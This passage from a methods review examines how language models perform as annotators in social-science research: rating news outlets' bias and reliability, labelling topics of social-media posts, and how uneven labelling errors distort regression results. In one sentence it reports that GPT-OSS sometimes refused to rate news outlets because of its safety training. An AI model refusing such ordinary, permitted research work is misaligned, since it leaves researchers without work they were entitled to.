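| Upper middle | 1,454 | 66% |
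| Lower middle | 1,487 | 73% |
| Lowest quarter | 1,413 | 93% |

GPT-4's ratings of obscure sites also agreed less with MBFC's. The correlation was 0.64 in the lowest quarter of sites by popularity and 0.91 in the upper-middle quarter. It fell to 0.77 for the most popular sites, perhaps because the training data contain conflicting opinions about them. GPT-4 rated *The Economist* centre-right, while MBFC rates it centre and two other rating services say it leans slightly left. Which rating is correct depends on how the centre is defined.

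Abstention also varied with political leaning. GPT-4 gave no rating to 75% of the sources that MBFC places in or near the centre, compared with 39% on the left and 50% on the right. Centrist sources made up 71% of the collection but only 54% of those that GPT-4 rated. Dropping the unrated sources would therefore make the press look more polarised than it is, even if every rating were correct. The difference between the groups remained after Hernandes and Corsi accounted for popularity. GPT-4 may abstain more on centrist sources because people write less about the politics of outlets with no obvious leaning.

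The high correlation comes largely from GPT-4 distinguishing left-leaning sources from right-leaning ones. Among sources that MBFC puts on the left or far left, the correlation was 0.12, so GPT-4's ratings were almost no help in identifying which were further left. The correlation is expected to be lower over two neighbouring steps of the scale than over all seven, but 0.12 is still very low.

Hernandes and Corsi asked GPT-4 to rate 50 of the unrated sources again and explain its answers. It rated only two and cited a lack of information for the other 48, even though five of those were among the most popular sources, including Wales Online.

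GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its abstention figures are mainly of historical interest. Forcing it to answer, as the news-topic study did with GPT-4o, would only have hidden the gaps by making it guess.

### Reliability without a definition

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. The models had to label each outlet either reliable or unreliable, and the researchers deliberately left both words undefined. They compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose raters assess editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. NewsGuard rates 1,188 of the sites as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

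The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These two models also gave the unreliable label to about three-quarters of the outlets that MBFC rates as having medium credibility. The models were given only two labels and no definition, so the standard for "reliable" depended on the model, and these two evidently applied a strict one.

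The errors also varied with the sites' political leaning. Loru and colleagues repeatedly sampled 40 sites for each combination of leaning and reliability, so that differences in group size could not produce the result. The models labelled reliable sites unreliable more often when the sites were right-leaning than when they were centrist or left-leaning. They tended to overestimate the reliability of centrist and left-leaning sites.

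Loru and colleagues suggest that this reflects associations in the training data, not a partisan preference. If extremist language and misinformation often occur together in that data, a model may also give an "unreliable" label to an accurate outlet that uses some of the same words. The models' keywords fit this explanation. When asked to justify their labels, the models often gave "bias" and "conspiracy" as keywords for unreliable sites, and picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages. But keywords are weak evidence of how a model reached a label, because it could list plausible keywords for a label it reached in some other way.

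The missing definition could also explain why the models rejected partisan outlets, but not why they rejected those on the right more often. An openly partisan newspaper can print corrections, name its owners and get its facts right, and so meet NewsGuard's standards while failing an everyday test of neutrality. The main experiment had no version with a definition, so it cannot show how many of the errors a definition would have prevented.

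In a smaller experiment, Loru and colleagues had agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate 27 Italian news sites. The agents chose five criteria from a list of six, such as factual accuracy and ownership transparency, then read the homepage and up to two articles. They identified all the unreliable sites but still had trouble with the reliable ones, so naming the criteria was evidently not enough for accurate classification. However, each criterion was a single question, and the agents were not told how to weigh the answers or where to set the threshold for reliability.

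Fifty non-experts followed the same procedure, and their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. An hour with a homepage and two articles may not provide the right evidence, because whether an outlet corrects its mistakes depends on what it did over months or years.

Much of the models' success seems to come from information about the outlet learned in training. When they received the domain without the homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Telling words in some domains may have helped, but the small drops suggest that the homepage added little, especially for GPT-4o mini. Relying on the domain may be fine for a famous outlet, but the domain of an unknown one provides almost no information, and the prompt gave the models no option to indicate this.

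### Whose idea of reliability?

NewsGuard and MBFC have their own definitions of a good outlet, and the public may not share them. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three open models with both experts and ordinary people. They asked the models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets by name, with no text from the outlets at all. The expert ratings came from MBFC, and the public ones from surveys that reported each political camp separately. These are the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

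| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed closely with the experts and much less with any political camp. For political leaning, however, the models' correlations with the three American camps were between 0.67 and 0.76, and for German outlets they were around 0.9 or higher with every camp. Republicans and Democrats largely agree about which outlets are on the right, but not about which ones deserve trust.

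Part of the disagreement about credibility may come from differences in what was rated. MBFC rates factual reporting, while respondents rated trustworthiness in the American survey and quality in the German one. Someone could think a newspaper gets its facts right but not trust it to choose the important ones. Wenzel Neves and colleagues group all three measures under "credibility", which makes comparison easier, but the experts and the public were not rating quite the same thing.

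They also suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow expert opinion, which is closer to the views of Democrats than of Republicans. The table is consistent with this explanation, but the explanation does not account for the result of Loru and colleagues, who counted errors against expert ratings. If models simply reproduced the experts' views, those errors would not fall more heavily on one side. Models could both follow expert opinion and make errors that favour one group of outlets, since a correlation of 0.8 allows for many such errors.

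The models may also agree with experts because their training data included the expert ratings. GPT-OSS named MBFC or AllSides, which supplied the American ratings of political leaning, in 1.8% of its explanations. Llama did so in 0.04% and Mixtral never did. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that two of the three models were trained on the expert ratings. But a model can mention a rating service without having memorised its ratings, and it can use a rating without naming the source, so these percentages are a poor measure of how often the models copied ratings. If they copied often, the correlation shows that a model can recall published ratings, which the researcher could have looked up.

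### Obscure outlets and outlets that change

Copied ratings would not help with outlets that nobody has rated, which are where researchers most need a model. Current models probably know more outlets than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the later studies don't test this well. Wenzel Neves and colleagues used outlets that pollsters ask the public about, and Loru and colleagues kept only outlets with a national or international focus. GPT-4 had failed to rate 81% of the newspapers it was tested on, many of which were presumably local.

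A model's willingness to rate an outlet is also not good evidence that it has information about that outlet. In the American and German study, Llama gave a valid rating every time. GPT-OSS gave one on 91% of first attempts and refused the rest, sometimes for lack of information and sometimes because of its safety training. It refused more often with German prompts than with English ones. Llama may have had information about every outlet, or it may have given ratings without it where GPT-OSS refused. A researcher could test this by adding a few invented outlets to the list and checking whether Llama rates them.

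A model's knowledge of an outlet can also be out of date. If a new owner turns a moderate newspaper into a partisan one, a model that sees only the name may keep giving the old label until it is trained on newer data. An alternative is to label what the outlet publishes. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Media Bias Detector*, using a system that collects news almost as it appears and has language models annotate it, including for political leaning. They study which topics an outlet covers and how it frames them, which a domain name doesn't reveal. Labeling articles takes far more text and computing than labeling a list of names, but it works even for a newspaper unfamiliar to the model, if the articles are available.

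## Labelling the topics of social-media posts

Unlike most news articles, a social-media post may not name the people and events it is about, because readers have already seen the comment above it, the attached photo or the day's news. Posts also contain a lot of slang, and many touch on several topics even when the codebook allows only one label. Published scores for topic labels range from about 66% to 97%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers define the topics and choose which posts to check.

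### Slang, targets and missing threads

Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, give concrete examples of what a model can miss. They tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, on 560 comments that people posted on YouTube and Twitter in 2021 to object to something another user had said. The categories were seven tactics. "Ad hominem" means attacking the other user, "content threat" means attacking what that user wrote, and "space control" includes telling the user to be quiet or leave. GPT-4 made mistakes such as these:

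- "Let's go Brandon" is a coded insult to Joe Biden and his supporters. GPT-4 explained that the comment seemed to be cheering on someone named Brandon.
- A comment beginning "Oh stfu and go away" is space control. GPT-4 chose content threat, apparently because the comment also mentioned murder, crime and racism.
- A row of clown and sheep emojis is a personal insult, but GPT-4 labelled it content threat.
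- "How much more dimwitted can you get?" insults a person. GPT-4 treated it as an attack on the person's argument.

People found content threats fairly easy to identify, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. When GPT-4 answered yes or no for each tactic separately, it found 64 of the 87 content threats, but it flagged about 370 of the 560 comments, for a precision of 17%. When it had to pick one of seven tactics, it found only 7 to 27 of the 87, depending on the prompt. The category's name may have made the results worse, since "content threat" doesn't sound like a criticism of an argument.

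Current models were probably trained on many explanations of "Let's go Brandon", but they will have the same trouble with slang that appears after their training. Knowing more slang also doesn't reveal whom an insult is aimed at. The earlier comments that these users were answering might have made the target clearer, but the collection didn't include them.

But adding the earlier comment does not always help. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to look for toxic comments among 1.25 million comments on news sites. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most crowd raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

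People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other, so Haiku's false flags made deeper replies look more toxic than they were. Among replies, this error added 1.29 percentage points per level of depth. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered increased the error to 1.59 points per level.

Whole threads are difficult for models too. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about 94 complete discussions on Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Exchange, for example about where an argument changes direction. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. Eighteen models averaged 43.9% when given the full thread and 55.0% when given only the part containing the answer. Human readers averaged 72.4% with the full thread. The best single result, from Claude Opus 4.7, was 63.0%.

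Answering these questions is harder than choosing a topic, and several of the models are old. Still, if a post makes no sense alone, adding the few comments it responds to is probably better than adding the entire thread. Yue and Vance's result is a reason to try this on a labelled sample first.

Images are easier to supply now that many models accept them. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X, about 71% of which had an image, video or animation attached. They gave Gemma 3 27B the text together with the images or with still frames from the videos. The text alone would not have been enough to identify the topic of a post with a caption like "Unbelievable".

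### Posts with more than one topic

A codebook that allows only one topic per post needs a rule for posts that have two. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese social-media comments about using chatbots as fortune-tellers, needed seven ranked tie-breaking rules and five further guidelines. Two human coders then reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.90 on topic and on the study's two other questions. When DeepSeek-V3.1 joined them as a third coder, overall agreement was only "moderate to substantial", with a three-coder version of kappa above 0.60. People can evidently learn a long list of tie-breaking rules, but the model seems to have followed the rules less well.

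Allowing several labels per post means coders don't have to choose just one, but it gives them more ways to differ. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law labelled 30 Reddit posts about legal advice from AI. The average overlap between their sets of labels (Jaccard similarity) was 0.64 for the area of law and 0.36 for a more detailed list of risks.

In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three models as coders and allowed only one topic per post. The posts came from Reddit communities for users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. In February 2023, one such app, Replika, removed erotic roleplay, and users wrote posts mourning the partner they felt they had lost. Such a post could be about a relationship, a change in the bot's personality or a company's policy, which fall under different topics in Fabes's list of six.

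Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash each labelled all 5,504 posts. They chose a primary topic, decided whether the post was about the user's relationship with their own bot, and identified the emotion that the user expressed:

| | Options | All three agreed | Two agreed | None agreed | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the user's own bot | 2 | 59.8% | 40.1% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
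| User's emotion | 4 | 55.1% | 39.8% | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| Primary topic | 6 | 49.3% | 40.9% | 9.8% | 0.60 |

(With two options, at least two of the three models must agree, so the 0.1% probably consists of invalid replies.)

All three models agreed on the primary topic for only about half the posts, and for one post in ten they chose three different topics. Fabes concludes that the yes-or-no question was by far the most reliable, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was highest for topic. Chance agreement is much more likely with only two options. Three coders assigning labels at random, in the proportions that Fabes finally reported, would all have agreed on about 26% of posts for the yes-or-no question and only about 5% for topic.

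Fabes used the majority label where there was one. For the roughly 540 posts that received three different topic labels, Fabes used GPT-4o's label, because it had matched the majority most often on the other posts. That is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right where there was no majority. Leaving these posts unresolved would have shown readers how much the topic counts depended on them.

To check the models' labels, Fabes labelled only 125 posts by hand, chosen to include many that the models had disagreed about, and matched the models on about 87% of labels. This figure combines all three questions, so the accuracy of the topic labels could be lower. The models labelled 341 of the 5,504 posts from the title alone because those posts had no body text.

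### Four questions about content moderation

The wording and subject of posts vary between studies, which makes it hard to see how much the category matters. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, come closer to isolating it. They took 3,962 tweets about content moderation (how platforms decide what users may post) from the project behind the 2023 comparison with crowd workers. Eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, labelled the tweets for four questions:

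| | Options | Tweets | Smallest option | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to content moderation | 2 | 3,179 | 41% | 0.88 |
| Presents moderation as a problem, a solution or neither | 3 | 1,500 | 30% | between 0.63 and 0.88 |
| Stance on Section 230 | 3 | 783 | 4.5% | 0.63 |
| Topic | 6 | 611 | none | between 0.63 and 0.88 |

Section 230 is the American law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. People agreed less about a tweet's stance on this law than about the tweet's topic, even though stance had three options and topic had six. A reader can often recognise topics such as Section 230 itself or Twitter's ban on Donald Trump from a word or two. To identify a stance, the reader has to work out what the writer wants. Someone who complains that platforms hide behind Section 230 may want it repealed, or may just be angry with the platforms.

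The comparison is imperfect because the stance tweets are a separate set from the others, and the rarity of one stance may have lowered kappa. The topic question also had fewer options in practice, because no tweet belonged to "other" and only six belonged to "Twitter support".

Relevance was the easiest question for people, but it still needed a careful rule. Under the codebook, a tweet by Trump that Twitter had marked as disputed is irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content and does not discuss moderation. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 59% accurate on relevance for the newest tweets. Gilardi and colleagues traced this to tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which their prompt gave no example. Pipal and colleagues put four labelled examples in their relevance prompt, and six of their eight models stayed above 83% accuracy even when a single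 prompt contained 1,000 tweets. Both the examples and the newer models may have helped.

Tweets are short, so researchers can save money by putting many in one prompt. For six of the eight models, putting 100 tweets in each prompt lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average and cut costs by more than 80%. With 1,000 tweets per prompt, most models lost 5 to 9 points of accuracy on the relevance question, but several became more accurate on the topic question.

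Pipal and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring tweets helped the models distinguish between topics. If so, a tweet's label may depend on which other tweets are in the prompt. The evidence for a gain is weak at the largest batch size, because all 611 topic tweets fitted into one prompt and each model labelled them only once.

### Merged topics

Törnberg and Chueri (2026), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used GPT-4.1 mini to label the topics of 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. They started with 12 topics but merged economic policy with welfare, identity with nationalism, and crime with security because their coders found the boundaries too fuzzy. This left nine topics for the model to assign.

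Merging topics can never reduce the share of tweets on which two coders agree. If "crime" and "security" are merged, coders who both chose "crime" still agree, and coders who chose one each now agree too. But merging also hides differences between the original topics. Törnberg and Chueri found that tweets about the economy were less uncivil than average, but this merged topic would hide it if tweets about welfare were much more uncivil than tweets about trade or taxes.

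Whether merging the two categories is acceptable depends on the study. These researchers mainly wanted to know whether populist parties are uncivil only because they talk about divisive subjects, and nine topics are enough for that. A study of the welfare state would need to keep the two categories separate and write a better rule for deciding which posts belong in each.

### Scoring only the posts that coders agree on

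Törnberg and Chueri tested the topic labels by having two people independently label 204 tweets. The coders chose the same topic for 173 tweets, and the main score included only these. Gilardi and colleagues had also scored only texts on which their coders agreed in a 2023 study. GPT-4.1 mini matched the agreed label on 143 of the 173 tweets (82.7%), with a kappa of 0.80.

Leaving out the other 31 tweets, on which the two coders disagreed, raises the score because these tweets are the most likely to lie on a boundary between topics. Any model can match at most one coder on each of them, so it can match each coder on at most 15.5 of the 31 on average. Adding these to the 143 matches on the remaining tweets gives 158.5 out of 204, so the model's average agreement with one coder on the full set cannot be higher than 77.7%.

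Törnberg and Chueri also report results for all 204 tweets, which many studies don't. The model's kappa was 0.78 with one coder and 0.71 with the other. These are the figures to compare with the agreement between the two coders, which was also measured on all 204. The paper gives that agreement as a kappa of 0.85, but the coders agreed on 173 of the 204 tweets, a raw agreement of 84.8%, and kappa has to be lower than that. If the nine topics were about equally common, kappa would be about 0.83. On the full set, the model agreed with the coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other, although the headline figure of 0.80 makes the two levels of agreement look almost equal.

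Leaving out tweets that the coders disagreed on is a reasonable way to test whether a model makes obvious mistakes. But the model labelled all 13.8 million tweets, including ones the coders would have disagreed on, so its score on the agreed tweets overstates how well it labelled the full collection.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* uses another generous scoring rule. It reports that the model agreed with at least one of the two researchers on the area of law for 87% of posts. This rule makes the model's task easier when the researchers disagree, because either of their labels counts as correct. The paper presents the figure only as a supplement to stricter ones.

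Drolsbach and colleagues checked nine of their ten topics, all except "other", by showing three people pairs of posts. The model had assigned the topic being checked to only one post in each pair, and the people chose which post fitted that topic better. Their choices matched the model's labels between 86% (crime) and 99% (technology) of the time, while guessing would match half the time. A post that mentions an arrest but is mainly about an election would also fit crime better than a football post, so a crime label could pass this test even if politics were the right topic. The test shows that the labels are far from random, but not how often the model would choose the right topic out of all ten.

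### Rare topics

For *PERCEPT*, Kalhor, Jafari and colleagues (2026) collected 6,800 posts from X, Instagram and the shopping site Digikala, all written in Persian with some English words. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave each post one of seven topics or the label "other". On a sample of 150 posts, its weighted F1 was 84.4% but its macro F1 was 65.6%.

Kalhor and colleagues attribute the gap to lower performance on the less frequent topics, which count as much as the common ones in macro F1. Very few posts could be enough to cause it. For example, if Gemini had an F1 of 87.5% on six of the eight labels and zero on the other two, its macro F1 would be 6 × 87.5 / 8, or 65.6%. If those two labels covered only five of the 150 posts, its weighted F1 would be 145 × 87.5 / 150, or 84.6%. Both numbers are very close to the published ones.

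This makes the macro score uncertain, since it could change a lot if Gemini labelled two or three posts differently. It also means the weighted score provides almost no information about the rare topics. Someone who wants to compare all the topics needs more posts from the rare ones before trusting either score.

Gemini also agreed better with the final reference labels (a kappa of 0.81) than the two annotators agreed with each other (0.74), but this doesn't mean that it was better than a person. The annotators agreed on 79.3% of the posts, and one of the researchers settled the rest. If that researcher always sided with one of the two annotators, the average annotator matched the final labels on about 90% of the posts (79.3% plus half of the remaining 20.7%), compared with 84.7% for Gemini.

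When a small sample is labelled for many topics, some topics may get no score. *r/ADHD* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label Reddit posts about time management for 14 themes and checked the labels on 30 posts. For ten themes, fewer than three posts had the theme according to most of the human coders, so the researchers did not report agreement. For the other four, alpha was 0.76–0.93 among people and 0.64–0.90 between people and the model, though one of these themes had only three posts. The researchers were right not to report agreement for the other ten, but most of the codebook remains untested.

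### What lies behind a score of 97%

The highest score comes from *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a new war changed what people shared on the social network Bluesky. Gemma 4 26B sorted 91 million posts into five categories, and the researchers estimate that 97.1% of the labels are correct.

They could not use a simple random sample to check this, because posts about any one war are a small part of the whole and the sample might have contained almost none. They instead drew posts separately from each category that the model had assigned, and one person labelled 239 of them without seeing the model's answers. This gives a precision for each category. To estimate accuracy for the whole collection, each precision counts in proportion to how often the model used that label:

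corpus accuracy = sum over categories of (share of posts with the label × precision of the label)

The shares in the last column below are invented to show how the calculation works. The other numbers are from the study.

| Model's label | Posts checked | Correct | Precision | Share of all posts (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political | 39 | 38 | 97.4% | 60% |
| Other political | 61 | 59 | 96.7% | 36% |
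| Israel–Palestine conflict | 52 | 52 | 100% | 2% |
| Russia–Ukraine conflict | 49 | 47 | 95.9% | 1% |
| Iran–US–Israel conflict | 38 | 33 | 86.8% | 1% |

With these shares, corpus accuracy is 0.60 × 97.4 + 0.36 × 96.7 + 0.02 × 100 + 0.01 × 95.9 + 0.01 × 86.8 = 97.1%. The first two rows contribute almost all of this. If only half of the posts labelled as about the Iran conflict were about it, corpus accuracy would still be 96.7%.

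The weighting is correct for estimating how many labels are right overall. But the study is about attention to the Iran conflict, so the relevant figure is the precision for that category, which is 86.8% (95% confidence interval 73% to 94%). It may be the lowest of the five because the category overlaps with the Israel–Palestine conflict. The model may also have learned little about the Iran war in training, because the war began in February 2026.

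Precision also doesn't count the posts about the conflict that the model labelled as something else. In a million posts with the invented shares, the model would label 10,000 as about the Iran conflict and get about 8,700 right. At the error rates in the table, about 27,000 of the posts it labelled "non-political" or "other political" would be mislabelled. If a fifth of those were really about the Iran conflict, the model would have missed about 5,400 such posts, and its recall would be only 62%. The true recall could be much higher or lower, because the 27,000 is extrapolated from three mistakes.

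The categories also made the posts easier to label, since there were only five and two were broad enough to cover nearly everything people post. Under the prompt, the model could choose a conflict only when the post "clearly" connected to it, and had to use only the post's own content without inferring background. Under these instructions, a post reading "so much for the ceasefire" on the night of an air strike does not count as being about any particular war, even if every reader knew which one it meant. This makes the labels easier to get right, but the counts then cover only posts that make their subject explicit. If people name a war in its first week and later only allude to it, the counts will show attention falling faster than it did.

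## How uneven errors distort conclusions

If the model in the Bluesky study missed the same share of posts about a war every week, every count would be too low but the trend would be right. Errors distort a comparison most when they are more common in one group than in another, or tend in a different direction in each group. Such errors can create, hide or reverse a difference between the groups, even if the labels are accurate on average.

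### Short and long posts

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 short posts with 1,000 long ones to see which are more often political. In fact, 10% of each are. A model finds 90% of the political posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the non-political short posts and 8% of the non-political long ones. (Long texts also attracted more false flags in the ritual study.)

| | Short posts | Long posts |
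|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 100 | 100 |
| Political posts found | 90 | 90 |
| Non-political posts wrongly flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Total labelled political | 108 (10.8%) | 162 (16.2%) |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 91.8% |

The labels are 94.5% accurate overall, which most researchers would consider very good. But anyone who counted them would conclude that long posts are political one and a half times as often as short ones, when both are political equally often. The same errors could also hide a real difference. If 16.1% of the short posts and 10% of the long ones were political, the model would label 16.2% of each group political.

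A less accurate model could lead to a better conclusion. If it wrongly flagged 10% of non-political posts, whatever their length, it would be 90% accurate and would label 18% of each group political. Both figures are far too high, but the researcher would correctly conclude that the groups don't differ. Equal error rates still shrink real differences, however. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.

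### Why more data does not help

Researchers usually make such comparisons with a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes when another variable, Z, goes up by one. Z might be the length of a post, its year or its author's party. If Y is the true label (1 for political, 0 for not) and e is the model's error, the model's label is Y + e. The error is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label.

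With one explanatory variable, the slope of the regression is the covariance of Z and the outcome (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of Z. Using the model's labels as the outcome gives

slope = Cov(Z, Y + e) / Var(Z) = Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z) + Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

The true slope is Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z), and the model's errors shift the estimate by Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z). When Z has only two values, this shift is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. The long posts have 72 false flags and 10 misses, for an average error of 0.062. The short posts have 18 false flags and 10 misses, for an average error of 0.008. The shift is therefore 0.054, which accounts for the whole gap between 10.8% and 16.2%.

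A slope can shift even if the errors cancel out overall. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give an example in which a model's predictions of how much people donate are δ/2 too high for one political group and δ/2 too low for the other. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

The formula does not include the number of texts. With 1,000 posts of each length, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.4 to 8.4 percentage points. With 100,000 of each, it runs from 5.1 to 5.7. Neither interval contains the true difference of zero, but the narrower one looks more trustworthy. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which the labels were 90% accurate. The estimate was still off by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about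 40% of the time.

### Similar scores, different conclusions

Two models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different texts. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show how this can affect a study's results by simulating 10,000 patients, half of whom take a new antibiotic. An annotator reads each patient's notes and labels whether they mention a harmful reaction. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression, where 0 means no effect. The shares of patients in the table are approximate and follow from the simulation's settings.

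| Annotator | Mistakes | Accuracy | Reactions, new drug | Reactions, other patients | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| A | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| B | Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| C | Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

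Annotators B and C have almost the same accuracy, but B's errors make the drug look much safer than it is, while C's make it look more dangerous. A makes more than twice as many errors as B, but A's labels give an estimate closer to the true effect.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the original annotators. One was a randomised trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. The estimated effect on the children's social studies essay scores was 0.44 when humans graded the essays, and ranged from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) when the models did. All eight model-based effects were positive and statistically significant, so they would still support the conclusion that the lessons work, but a school weighing the cost of the lessons could decide differently at 0.19 than at 0.35.

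Ordinary noise in the models' scores may explain part of the shortfall, since noise lowers an effect measured in standard deviations, but it does not explain the order of the models. GPT-OSS 120B's scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave a fairly modest effect. Gemma's correlated at only 0.65 and gave the largest effect. Choosing the model that agreed best with people would therefore not have given the estimate closest to the one from human scores.

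The other study was about economic news on Russian state television. In the original analysis, which used crowd workers' labels, the broadcasts linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some of the models, including GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same result. Labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B reversed it, so a researcher using either model would have concluded that state television tends to blame officials for bad news.

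Gemma and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, so they probably applied different criteria for attributing news to an official. A fuller definition might have reduced the disagreement. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the category's definition as to the models.

### How often the conclusion changes

Two studies are too few to show how common such reversals are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks from published datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis,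 they checked whether a regression on the model's labels led to the same conclusion as one on the reference labels.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the reference labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that the reference labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reverses a difference that the reference labels show | 4% | 16% | 4% |
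| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models, and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest. Overall risk is the average of the rate of false differences and the combined rate of missed and reversed differences. By this measure, the smallest models were barely better than random labels.

Random labels rarely produced a false difference between groups because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels did so three times as often, which suggests that its errors were related to the groups. A high F1 score did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found a model and prompt with an F1 of 93% and a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

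The 31% probably overstates the risk for a careful study today. GPT-4o is old, and about half of the hypotheses compare texts that contain some keyword with texts that don't, a split that could easily be related to a model's errors. The conclusions also depend on whether a result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. A few changed labels can move a result across the threshold if it is already close, and error rates for such results approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, so borderline results explain only part of the risk.

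Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

### When the label is the explanatory variable

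In these studies, the model labelled the outcome. A researcher can also use a model's label as the explanatory variable, for example by having the model decide which jobs are remote and then comparing their pay with that of other jobs. Errors now put jobs in the wrong group. Office jobs that the model wrongly flags end up among the remote ones, and remote jobs that it misses end up among the office ones. Each group becomes a mixture, so the gap in average pay between them shrinks. If the errors have nothing to do with pay, then

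estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of flagged jobs that are not remote − share of unflagged jobs that are remote)

If 10% of the jobs flagged as remote are not remote and 5% of the unflagged jobs are remote, the estimated gap between remote and non-remote jobs is 85% of the true one. Random noise in a numerical outcome such as pay would make the estimate less precise but would not shrink it on average.

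*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that labeling errors can distort conclusions much more when they are related to pay. Farahat had Qwen2.5 7B label 35,618 American job postings from LinkedIn as fully remote or not. Employers had marked 13.4% of the postings as remote. The table gives the estimated pay gap between remote jobs and others, comparing jobs within ten groups based on industry, seniority and type of work. A gap of 0.15 log points means about 16% higher pay.

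| How jobs were classified as remote | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' own markings | 0.150 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 |
| Model's labels without the false flags | 0.077 |
| Model's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses in each group, chosen at random | 0.128 |

A common way to check such labels is to read some of the flagged postings. The model would have passed this check easily, since about 95% of the postings it flagged were remote according to their text. However, it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and these paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it found in the same group. Removing the false flags barely changed the estimate, while removing the misses brought it almost exactly to the employers' figure.

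The model tended to find remote jobs when a short posting stated near the top that the job was remote, but often missed them when a long posting mentioned it once, in the middle or at the end. It missed 45% of the remote jobs with the shortest postings and 63% of those with the longest. Long postings also tend to be for better-paid jobs. If the model had missed the same number of remote jobs at random, the error in the pay gap would have been about two-thirds smaller.

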